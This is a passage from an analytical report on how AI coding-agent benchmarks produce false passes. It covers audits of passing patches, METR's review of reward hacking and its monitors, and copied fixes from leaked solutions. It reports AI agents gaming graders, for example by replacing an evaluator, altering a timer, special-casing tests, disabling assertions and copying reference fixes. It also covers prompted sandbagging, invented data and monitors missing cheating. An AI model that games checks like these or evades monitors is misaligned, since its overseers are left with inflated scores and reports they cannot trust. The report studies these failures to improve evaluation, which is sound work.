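Differences between the samples explain some of the gap. Rajan used the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches, and their passing work may be better than average. Rajan also left out ten tasks that somebody had already fixed or excluded, which probably removed some of the weakest graders. But that exclusion can't explain much of the gap. TestJack's data contain about 55 runs per task, so ten tasks account for at most about 550 passing runs. Even if TestJack had refuted all of those, it would still have refuted 30% of the other passing runs.

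The rules for confirming an error matter more. Rajan again ran each patch and the reference solution and compared the results. They differed on a stated requirement for 542 of the 1,344 patches (40.3%), close to TestJack's rate. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the two audits detect a similar number of departures from the reference solution and then treat them very differently.

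TestJack can refute a run based on one such departure. Rajan had two models judge the 542 patches separately, and only 47 were judged wrong by both. A stricter model review of the 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, dismissed 20 as harmless and left 15 unresolved. Rajan does not count the unresolved ones, but even all 47 would be only 3.5% of the passing patches.

A task from Yao and colleagues shows how two careful reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same patch. The task is to write a cookie store for HTTPX, a library for making web requests, that sends cookies marked "Secure" only over HTTPS. One patch also sends them over encrypted WebSocket connections. That breaks the rule as written, and TestJack refuted the patch. But because the connection is encrypted, a reviewer who asks whether the patch does harm could reasonably accept it. Another patch loses the "Secure" mark when it imports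 cookies and can then send them unencrypted, which no reviewer should accept.

Requiring all three reviewers to agree will also miss some genuine errors. If each reviewer recognises 70% of wrong patches, and they err independently, only 34% of the wrong patches get all three votes. But this alone can't explain the difference between the two audits. For all 542 patches to be wrong and only 12 confirmed, each reviewer would have to miss about 72% of them. However, models tend to make the same mistakes, so reviewers who share a lenient standard could miss more errors than this calculation allows.

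Rajan calls the count a lower bound, and new tests support that. Rajan produced them for the eight tasks that the 12 wrong patches belong to. When run on all 437 passing patches for those tasks, from every model on the leaderboard, the tests rejected 31: the 12 already known and 19 that nobody had reviewed.

The audits also differ on how they treat requirements that the task never states. Rajan counts only stated requirements. Yao and colleagues count an implied requirement if at least half of the models with passing runs meet it, reasoning that readers can evidently work it out. If most of these models miss it, Yao and colleagues blame the description. One task description introduces a setting that shows whether a log display is following the newest entries, but does not say what the setting should show when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 passing runs chose one interpretation and the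 reference solution uses the other, so Yao and colleagues did not count the difference as a fault in the runs.

That seems right for this case, but the rule makes a patch's grade depend partly on which other models took part. Models may also skip a clear requirement, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. By their rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 descriptions are underspecified.

TestJack's verdicts are also less stable than one might expect from executed tests. Yao and colleagues built a cheaper version that reuses each test on all passing runs of the same task. On DeepSWE it refuted 64% of the passing runs, but the full audit refuted only half of those, or about 32% of all passing runs. At least one version refuted about 76%. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified descriptions.

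The 0.9% is probably well below the true share of false passes, and 43.5% is probably too high as an estimate of how many patches a developer would call broken. Rajan, who offers a scanner for weak tests, has no obvious reason to understate the problem, but no person labelled the patches in either audit. The closest human evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who judged 29% of the differing patches they examined to be wrong. If the same share held for Rajan's 542, about 12% of the passing patches would be wrong. This is only a rough guess, because DeepSWE's tasks are longer, all 542 patches differ on a stated requirement, and Wang and colleagues left two-thirds of their sample undecided. Datacurve's task writers could settle many such cases, because they know what they meant each task to require.

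## METR's manual review of agent transcripts

Because some exploits show up only in the transcript, METR also has people read transcripts before it publishes a model's results.

### Two filters for o3's runs

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on METR's tasks. "Reward hacking" is a common name for using exploits, and METR's counts of it include failed attempts.

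The runs came from two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST consists of software tasks, many of which a program grades as pass or fail. RE-Bench consists of AI research problems in which the agent tries to score as high as it can, for instance by making a program run faster. METR used a different filter for each collection to choose transcripts for manual review.

On RE-Bench, METR staff looked for unusually high scores. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program returned an answer the scorer had already calculated and stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time, so it appeared to produce the right result almost instantly. In a task involving programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success, which allowed a trivial program to score 100%.

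This filter does not work on HCAST, where scores cannot exceed 1 and a pass gained by cheating gets the same score as an honest one. METR instead had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts and report suspected cheating. A model used this way is called a monitor.

Both filters flagged many runs without cheating, so people had to review the flagged ones. This was easy when o3 described its strategy openly. In other cases, METR found that the reviewer had to know the task and read the code carefully to tell whether the model had cheated. For example, a very fast program may be a clever optimisation or a trick that works only on the scorer. METR's staff warn that they might lose confidence in their manual review as models improve.

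Some runs were hard to classify even after careful reading. In the contest task, agents often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training. The staff excluded another task, which allowed only a small set of operations. Many agents used forbidden operations and often scored very highly, but the staff couldn't tell whether they had broken the rule to score higher or had forgotten it.

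### Reading every run

The high-score filter detected reward hacking in three RE-Bench task families (groups of similar tasks). The staff then read every o3 run in those families and found far more cases, because many of o3's attempts at reward hacking had failed and so did not produce unusual scores.

Most of the additional cases were probably not false passes, since a low score is about right for a run whose exploit failed. The full reading mainly changed the estimate of how often o3 tried to cheat, which a review of only high-scoring runs would badly understate. It could also catch an exploit that raised a poor result to an average one, which the filter would miss.

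METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. In a small replication by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, o3 cheated on the same task in 10 out of 10 runs. These rates are shares of all runs, including failures, so they are neither false-pass shares nor miss rates.

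METR's main explanation for the gap is that agents can see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. This makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the agents ran with different supporting software.

The staff also searched RE-Bench more thoroughly. They read every run in three families, but on HCAST they relied on a monitor they describe as crude. This could explain some of the gap but surely not all of it, since the monitor would have had to miss about 98% of the cheating on HCAST for the true rates to be equal.

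METR had tried to prevent this by testing the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand. But people rarely cheat in the ways o3 did, so trial runs with them are a poor way to discover loopholes. The staff know of only one human tester who cheated like this, although testers earned more for higher scores. Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of o3's behaviour. When the staff asked it 10 times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

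### What each filter missed

To compare the filters, METR applied both to RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both filters found the same two real cases. The monitor also found two that the high-score filter missed, and the high-score filter found one that the monitor missed.

The monitor caught four of the five known cases, and the high-score filter caught three. Five cases are too few to show which filter is better, and both may have missed others. METR concluded that its totals might be significant underestimates. This matters most for HCAST, where only the monitor could work.

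In a pilot with OpenAI, METR tested a monitor on o3's private reasoning, which outside users cannot normally see. OpenAI ran the monitor on 2,752 of the queries METR had previously sent to o3, then shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones from the rest with METR. METR staff confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking.

This is good evidence that the monitor's strongest flags were right, but weak evidence about what it missed. Even if all 10 random cases were clean, about a quarter of the remaining queries could still involve reward hacking.

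### MALT, a test for monitors

METR needed transcripts with reliable labels to measure how often its monitors were wrong. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand.

| Type of transcript | Number | Reviewed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious behaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 | Yes |
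| Suspicious behaviour without prompting | 171 | Yes |
| Confirmed benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

For the prompted transcripts, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, which means to do badly on purpose, by sabotaging tasks, refusing them or otherwise holding back. A second model then edited the written reasoning to remove any mention of these instructions.

Prompting models to reward-hack did not work well, so the evidence on reward hacking comes from 103 unprompted examples. METR staff found these by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and having models classify transcripts. People reviewed every example before including it.

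METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign transcripts are mislabelled. The estimate probably comes from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, since people reviewed nearly all of those models' runs. In the dataset, 65 of the two models' 1,053 reviewed runs (6.2%) contained one of the listed behaviours. At a 6% rate, about 490 of the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts would contain one, nearly three times the 171 unprompted cases that people had confirmed.

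That extrapolation is shaky because the unreviewed runs mostly come from older models, which may have behaved differently. The behaviours also include giving up early and reasoning about being tested, neither of which results in a false pass. But the estimate suggests that searching for suspicious runs misses many cases.

### How well monitors matched the labels

Each monitor rated transcripts from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating). The best one, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, which means it would rate a random reward-hacking transcript as more suspicious than a random benign one about 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the best AUROC was 0.91.

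METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of benign runs during an evaluation. At that false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

If an agent cheated in seven of 1,000 runs, the rate that the staff found for o3 on HCAST, a monitor this accurate would catch about six of the seven but also flag about 50 honest runs. People would need to read about 56 transcripts instead of 1,000. Only about one flag in nine would be correct, so marking every flagged run as a failure would mostly penalize honest runs.

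The 87% is probably too optimistic for exploits in general. The dataset includes only exploits that one of the search methods found and a person recognised, so it probably lacks the ones that are hardest to spot. The reward-hacking test also left out runs whose only label was a hardcoded solution. These are close to what this report calls special-cased tests, and a monitor could be much better or worse at spotting them.

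Monitors also missed some obvious cases. In one run, the agent altered the clock that the scorer relied on, which made its program appear 1,000 times faster. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, o4-mini, rated the run 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without tampering with any timers.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AI monitors reviewing GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. But in METR's evaluations, the monitors missed a few obvious cases that METR found by other methods.

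Access to the model's reasoning made little difference to how well monitors detected reward hacking, probably because the exploit is usually visible in the code, though few of the examples included reasoning. Reasoning mattered more for sandbagging, where a deliberate mistake can look accidental.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for February describes a harder test, in which agents pursued a second task alongside an HCAST task and monitors tried to catch them. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. A monitor that works well on today's agents may therefore do worse on stronger ones unless it improves too.

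### Time horizons and the review behind them

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure of ability, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The staff estimate how long each task takes people, usually by timing contractors. The agent then attempts each task six times, about 1,000 runs in total. From the results, the staff fit a logistic curve for the probability of success, which can be written as

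p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half.

Before fitting the time-horizon curve, METR looks for cheating. Models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. The whole evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks. A published time horizon therefore includes a slow re-audit, but people don't necessarily read the unflagged runs.

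### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in its standard agent set-up. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon changed enormously with the treatment of these runs:

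| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Dropping runs with cheating avoids this problem but left no data for several informative long tasks. It also probably overestimates the model's ability, since cheating is likely more common on tasks the model can't solve. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do.

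METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its task suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger estimates would be doubtful even without cheating. The staff judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the evaluation before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

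The true time horizon could also be below 11.3 hours. If reviewers missed an exploit that worked, the run counts as a success under all three treatments, which inflates the estimate.

### One missed exploit on a long task

A missed exploit usually matters more on a long task than on a short one, because the suite has far fewer long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading models' time horizons that year.

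In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on two-hour tasks. The suite also has five 16-hour tasks, and the agent attempts each one six times. It solves one of them on all six attempts and never solves the other four, so it succeeds in 6 of 30 runs, or 20%. The curve through these two rates gives a time horizon of 5.7 hours.

Now suppose the agent finds an exploit for some of the four tasks it can't solve, uses it in all six runs, and nobody notices:

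| 16-hour tasks with a missed exploit | Apparent successes on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 30 | 5.7 hours |
| 1 | 12 of 30 | 10 hours |
| 2 | 18 of 30 | 38 hours |

With two exploited tasks, the estimate is more than twice the length of the longest task. With three, the agent appears to do equally well on both groups, and the curve never falls to 50%. METR's real suite has over a hundred tasks, which limits the effect of any single one. But a time horizon near or beyond the longest tasks depends on how steeply the success rate falls, and only a few tasks provide evidence about that.

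The error also affects other parts of the curve. METR (2026) notes that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. Better results on tasks that a model solves 20% of the time can even lower the estimated task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

An agent could also realistically use the same exploit in all six runs, since o3 cheated in every run of one task. A monitor that misses the exploit in one run may well miss it in all six. A person who recognises it once knows what to look for in the other five, so it is worth reading every run of a task after finding one case of cheating.

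Models also have more reason to cheat on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated, and a false pass on these tasks distorts the estimate most.

METR's November 2026 update should help because it adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also adds more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them by hand and found none useful. An agent can't pass a task like that by tampering with a test script, though it could still try to mislead the people scoring its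 work.

### When visible cheating declines

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents. This suggested that more dangerous tendencies would also have been noticed. METR's staff wrote that they could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

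In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026), Cawley covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The simplest explanation is that developers have made real progress, for example by training models to follow the evaluator's intent. But the rate of detected cheating would also fall if models had become better at hiding it.

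How developers train their models affects which explanation is more likely. In its review of o3, METR warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor detects cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. The staff preferred to use the monitor to find exploits and then fix the scoring function. They do not think pre-release testing can establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and believe evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

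## Special-cased tests and copied fixes in passing runs

Developers also train models on passing runs, so a false pass can become an example for a new model to imitate. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained on 5,016 transcripts from SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by putting bugs into working code. Its developers kept a transcript only if its patch passed the task's tests.

### Wrong patches in training data

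Rajan recovered the submitted patch from 3,973 of these transcripts. Only 280 matched the gold patch, which in SWE-smith simply removes the added bug. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 projects and had a model write scripts that ran it and the gold patch on the same inputs. The scripts gave a usable result for 873 patches:

| Result compared with the gold patch | Patches | Share |
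|---|---|---|
| Same on every input tried | 343 | 39.3% |
| Different, but only on inputs the issue does not describe | 361 | 41.4% |
| Different on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |

A model then reviewed the 169 patches in the last row. It labeled 60 wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless (a different order or format, for instance) and 18 unclear. A second model, which was not given the first one's verdicts, labeled 56 of the same 60 wrong, plus another 32. The share of wrong patches is 6.4% counting only those that both models labeled wrong, and 10.5% counting those that at least one did.

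No person labelled any of these patches. Human labels matter less here because the differences came from running the code, and the reviewing models could only dismiss those differences. For 55 of the 60, Rajan also has a test that the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails. A larger gap is that Rajan left unreviewed the 361 patches that differed only on other inputs, and some of those are probably wrong too.

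At least two of the 60 special-case the test. One patch makes the program ignore a single location in a nested data structure, the one the test checks. In another task, the test generates random numbers from a fixed starting point so that every run gives the same result. The patch recognises that starting point and returns answers from a table the model wrote.

Other wrong patches are just incomplete or careless. One loads only 400 of a library's 589 lexers (components that split code into tokens), and another drops security checks from a login service. The 6.9% includes these patches, so the rate of special-casing alone must be lower.

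Rajan later searched the remaining transcripts, bringing the total to 324 wrong patches, or 6.5% of the 5,016. Similar checks found 26 wrong patches among 485 (5.4%) in the training data of another open model, R2EGym-32B, and 9 among 384 (2.3%) in a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, where the review was stricter. Two of those nine came from tasks whose tests cover only unrelated work in the same pull request, so a patch that did nothing to fix the issue could still pass.

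Rajan does not claim that these examples made the trained models worse, and cites an experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points.

### Special-casing during evaluations

CAISI looked for similar behaviour in its own past evaluations, in which five models had each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five tasks with code that clearly would not work as a real fix. CAISI found no such passes by the other four models.

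In one of o4-mini's tasks, an assertion (a check that stops the program when a condition is false) failed because some keys and values overlapped. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but the model disabled the assertion instead.

Five passes are 1% of o4-mini's runs and 0.2% of all the runs CAISI searched on this benchmark. Hamin and Edelman present the 0.2% as a lower bound. Because CAISI also searched failing runs, the share of passes that were false would be somewhat higher. The highest rate, 4.8%, came from a security benchmark where the agent has to attack a server through one particular vulnerability. Several models overloaded the server instead, and the grader accepted that.

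Models did most of the reading. CAISI reported cases that several reviewer models rated at an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. People confirmed the successful ones, so those are reliable, but nobody knows how many cases the reviewer models missed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may not catch behaviour this rare. A random sample of 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts would have had only about a 40% chance of including any of the five cases.

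CAISI also found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All five models edited test files on some SWE-bench Verified tasks, for example to skip a failing test. This never worked, because the grader restores the files before running them.

A model can also pass a test by targeting the quantity the test measures. Yao and colleagues describe a DeepSWE task whose test checks that one compressed file is smaller than another. A submitted patch cut the end off the file whenever it was too large. This made the file unreadable, but the run passed because the test didn't open it.

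### How agents copy a fix

An agent with internet access can look up the public fix for a SWE-bench task. Sometimes the agent can find the fix offline, because the task's copy of the project includes later changes.

CAISI found few successful cases in its older runs. OpenAI's o3 solved two SWE-bench Verified tasks after reading a newer version of the code. Claude Opus 4 looked at some later changes to the projects, but never at the fix for the issue it was working on. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 found answers online in three runs and o3 in one.

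The software around a model can also copy solutions. The *leaderboard integrity update* from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, describes a ForgeCode agent that starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs, it downloaded the task's solution and put it in that file. The maintainers changed those scores to zero. They also removed a submission from QuantFlow, which had uploaded every task's tests along with its agent. The company called this an accident.

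Terminal-Bench separates reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a loophole, from cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about the tasks. Both produce false passes, and they can be hard to tell apart. The maintainers list ForgeCode's case as cheating but gave it a score of zero, the penalty for reward hacking. They now require a transcript for every passing run and plan to have a model read each one.

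### Scale AI's three labels

The largest audit of passing transcripts comes from Scale AI. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 of them, from five benchmarks, and gave each one of three labels:

- A *legitimate* pass reflects the ability the task was meant to measure. This is the default.
- An *unearned* pass does not reflect that ability, but there is too little evidence that the agent exploited something on purpose.
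- An *unearned violation* needs evidence of a specific exploit or misrepresentation, of the agent's intent, and of an effect on the graded result.

In one violation, Claude Fable 5 had to write a test for a web project, but it downloaded the project's own version and submitted an exact copy. In one unearned pass, the agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one that the grading criteria required.

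The boundary between unearned results and violations is not always clear. One agent wrote a program to reproduce an image and added a correction for part of a single row of pixels, which moved the similarity score just above the pass mark. Luo and colleagues labelled this unearned, not a violation, though it looks a lot like a special-cased test. Some violations don't exploit the benchmark. For example, when a weather service refused a request for old data, Fable 5 invented temperatures and attributed them to Japan's weather agency.

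Models assigned the labels. A program first searched each transcript for warning signs, such as commands that read the project's history, and then a model judge read it and chose a label. A second judge challenged that label by looking for violations in passes the first judge had called legitimate and testing the evidence against the passes it had not. If the two disagreed, another model decided.

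### The human check

To validate the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 transcripts. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate in 34 cases (87%), but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. All five disagreements went the same way, with one researcher consistently harsher. Together with the results for all three labels, these figures fit only one set of counts:

| | Lenient researcher: unearned | Lenient researcher: legitimate |
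|---|---|---|
| Harsh researcher: unearned | 33 | 5 |
| Harsh researcher: legitimate | 0 | 1 |

Here "unearned" includes violations. The harsh researcher called 38 of the 39 passes unearned and the lenient one called 33 unearned. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree in

(38/39 × 33/39) + (1/39 × 6/39) = 82.84%

of cases. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

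κ = (87.18 − 82.84) / (100 − 82.84) = 0.25.

The researchers agreed on most of the 39 transcripts, but nearly all of the passes were unearned, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. A sample this lopsided shows little about whether people can tell the two kinds of pass apart, and the low kappa doesn't prove that the researchers labelled badly.

The model judges matched the researchers on all 31 transcripts where both researchers had chosen the same one of the three labels. This is some evidence that the violations the judges report are real. But the 31 transcripts exclude the eight hardest cases and include at most one legitimate pass, so the check provides almost no evidence about how many bad passes the judges mistake for good ones. The judges found no unearned pass or violation in over 90% of the tasks that models passed in this audit, and any cases they missed would be among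 those tasks.

### From 24% to 73%, then down to zero

Most violations occurred on the original SWE-bench Pro. Models had a violation on 138 of the 458 tasks they passed there (30%), counting each model's tasks separately, compared with 58 of 2,933 (2%) on the other four benchmarks combined. The most common type was copying a reference solution.

The rates on SWE-bench Pro changed dramatically between models:

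| Model | Developer | Passed tasks compared | With a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | OpenAI | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Luo and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive, mainly because they took the runs as they found them. The comparisons don't establish that models learned to cheat and then stopped. Some set-ups may have let agents reach the project's history or the internet, where they could find a fix to copy, while others did not. A change in the set-up could explain part of the fall.

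The two developers' models also attempted different samples of tasks, 70 for Anthropic's and 104 for OpenAI's, so GPT-6 Astra's 0% should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 68%, not with Fable 5's 73%. Both older OpenAI models passed all 104 of their tasks, which suggests that the tasks were chosen partly because those models had passed them.

Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and the other models had one. A task is counted as having a violation if any passing attempt contains one, so the extra attempts could only raise Opus 4.7's rate, and the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than it looks.

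The comparison also covers only tasks that a model passed. If a model stops copying and then fails a task, that task no longer counts toward its violation rate. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had a violation on 12 of those 13. But this explains little of the fall in the rate, because on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four.

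The fall is too large to be chance. Newer models may well be better behaved, but these data can't rule out a change in access as the explanation.

### Copied fixes and true ability

A copied fix is a false pass, but the model might have passed without copying. An agent may look up a fix because that is quicker than writing one.

Suppose a model passes a share *c* of all tasks by copying, and could have solved a share *h* of those by itself. Closing the leak should then lower its score by

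*c* × (1 − *h*).

The score is exactly right if *h* is 1, even though every copied pass is false, but it falls by the full amount of copying if *h* is 0.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* provides the numbers to estimate *h*. Jain works at Cursor, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI by selling a coding assistant with its own model, Composer. An auditor model reviewed 731 SWE-bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without access to the pass/fail results. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web, instead of working it out.

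Cursor then removed the projects' history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Copied fixes had accounted for 63% of its original passes, or about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14. That implies an *h* of about 74%, so the model could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without copying.

This is a rough estimate. It relies on the auditor's 63%, for which Jain reports no human check. Blocking the web also removes documentation that an honest agent might use, which would make *h* too low. The model may also remember some fixes from training, in which case *h* overstates what it can work out.

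While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues also found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 (68%) of those tasks. It may have failed some of the other 114 by chance, since a model that solves a task once will not always solve it again.

Dan and colleagues also cite a result that shows how large this effect might be. When a different team blocked the leaks in SWE-bench Pro, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, so most of the 186 lost passes must have depended on the leaks.

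Models may need an exploit to pass some tasks but not others. Three models had passed a robot-modelling task by downloading an existing description of the robot. After Luo and colleagues repaired the task by blocking internet access, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. But GPT-6 Astra passed 96 of its 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks without a detected violation. These included at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited something, so an exploit was not necessary to pass them.

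An audit that counts every copied pass as a failure would overcorrect, giving Opus 4.8 a score of about 32% when the model scores 73% without the leaks. METR faced the same choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the detected cheating. Rerunning the tasks with the leak closed is a better way to find the true score than subtracting the copied passes.

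### Leaks and rankings

Even when most copied passes would have held up, the rest can distort comparisons between models, because some models copy far more than others. Jain also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with projects in several programming languages:

| Model | Usual set-up | Leaks closed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% | −9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | −7.5 |
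| Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% | −0.3 |

Closing the leaks cuts Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from almost 15 points in the usual set-up to six. Composer 2.5 goes from three points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than four behind.

Cursor has an interest in showing that its competitors' scores are inflated, and Jain recommends private benchmarks like Cursor's own. But Jain also reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The before-and-after scores come from running tests, so they do not depend on the auditor's judgment.

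*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) supports the general finding. During a manual inspection, its developers noticed that they had removed later changes only from the Python projects in SWE-bench Multilingual. They then removed them from the other projects too and compared eight models' scores before and after. None scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0.

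Jain measured smaller drops for Opus 4.7, between 1.6 and 5.1 points depending on the effort setting, even though Cursor had also blocked the web. The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Jain also saw more attempts to find the fix when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

### When one leak closes

Agents sometimes find another way to protected information after one is blocked. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had read a protected solution. Luo and colleagues blocked the route it had used, and the recorded exploit no longer worked when they repeated it. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers deleted the copy, no agent reached the protected material in the next attempts.

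Blocking the internet can also lead to another exploit. In V2's runs, some agents could not download a library they needed, so they built a fake version. These runs passed when the grader worked in the agent's own environment. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the task before running the tests, which removes any fake library outside the patch. It doesn't remove fakes inside the patch, so they check for those separately.

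## Why the slow reviews found more: time, expertise, access and execution

Reviewers in a slow re-audit usually have more time, expertise and material than the original graders, and they sometimes run the code, so a higher error count doesn't show which of these differences helped. The table compares the main re-audits done by people.

| Case | Routine check | Who re-checked | Time or reviewers | What they could see or run | What changed |
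|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels (Northcutt and colleagues) | Stored label | Researchers and an experienced labeller | 67 seconds per image | Images, and information on unfamiliar classes | 16% of unflagged images had a label problem |
| ImageNet mistakes (Vasudevan and colleagues) | Key with several labels per photo | Five researchers | Vote, then discussion | Labelling guide, similar photos, image search | 298 of 676 apparent mistakes removed |
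| MMLU (Gema and colleagues) | Answer key | 14 experts | Three per question in five subjects | Original sources, textbooks, official websites | 6.49% of questions had an error |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Zhai and colleagues) | Answer key, after a brief review | Subject specialists | Several expert teams | Question, answer, worked solution, models' attempts | 1,143 of 2,500 questions repaired |
| SWE-bench Verified tasks (OpenAI) | Hidden tests, after a screening by three developers | Software engineers | At least six per task | Task, tests and apparently models' patches | 82 of 138 tasks flawed |
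| SWE-bench Pro tasks (OpenAI) | Hidden tests | Software engineers | Five per task | Description, tests and gold patch, then transcripts | 249 of 731 tasks broken |
| SWE-bench Pro tasks (Dan and colleagues) | Hidden tests | 23 contracted engineers | About two hours per task | Task files, and test runs of newly written solutions | 142 of 200 flagged tasks removed or edited |
| Passing patches (METR) | Hidden tests | Four project maintainers | Ordinary code review | Patch and project, but no automatic checks | Nearly half rejected, after adjustment |
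| Passing patches (Wang, Pradel and Liu) | Hidden tests | One researcher, with a colleague for unclear cases | One or two per patch | Results of running each patch beside the gold patch | About 11% wrong |
| o3's runs (METR) | Task scorer | METR staff | Every run in three task families | Full transcripts | Far more cheating attempts than the scores had revealed |

The known review times range from about a minute per photo to about two hours per coding task, but spending more time per item did not always uncover more errors. On the flagged ImageNet images that both groups judged, the slower experts confirmed fewer errors than the crowd. The additional errors the experts found were in images the crowd had never received, so part of the apparent benefit of slow review there came from checking more images.

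SWE-bench Verified is different because the engineers found flaws in tasks that earlier reviewers had already approved. But twice as many people reviewed each task this time, and they probably had a strong model's failed patches to look at.

### Reading speed and time pressure

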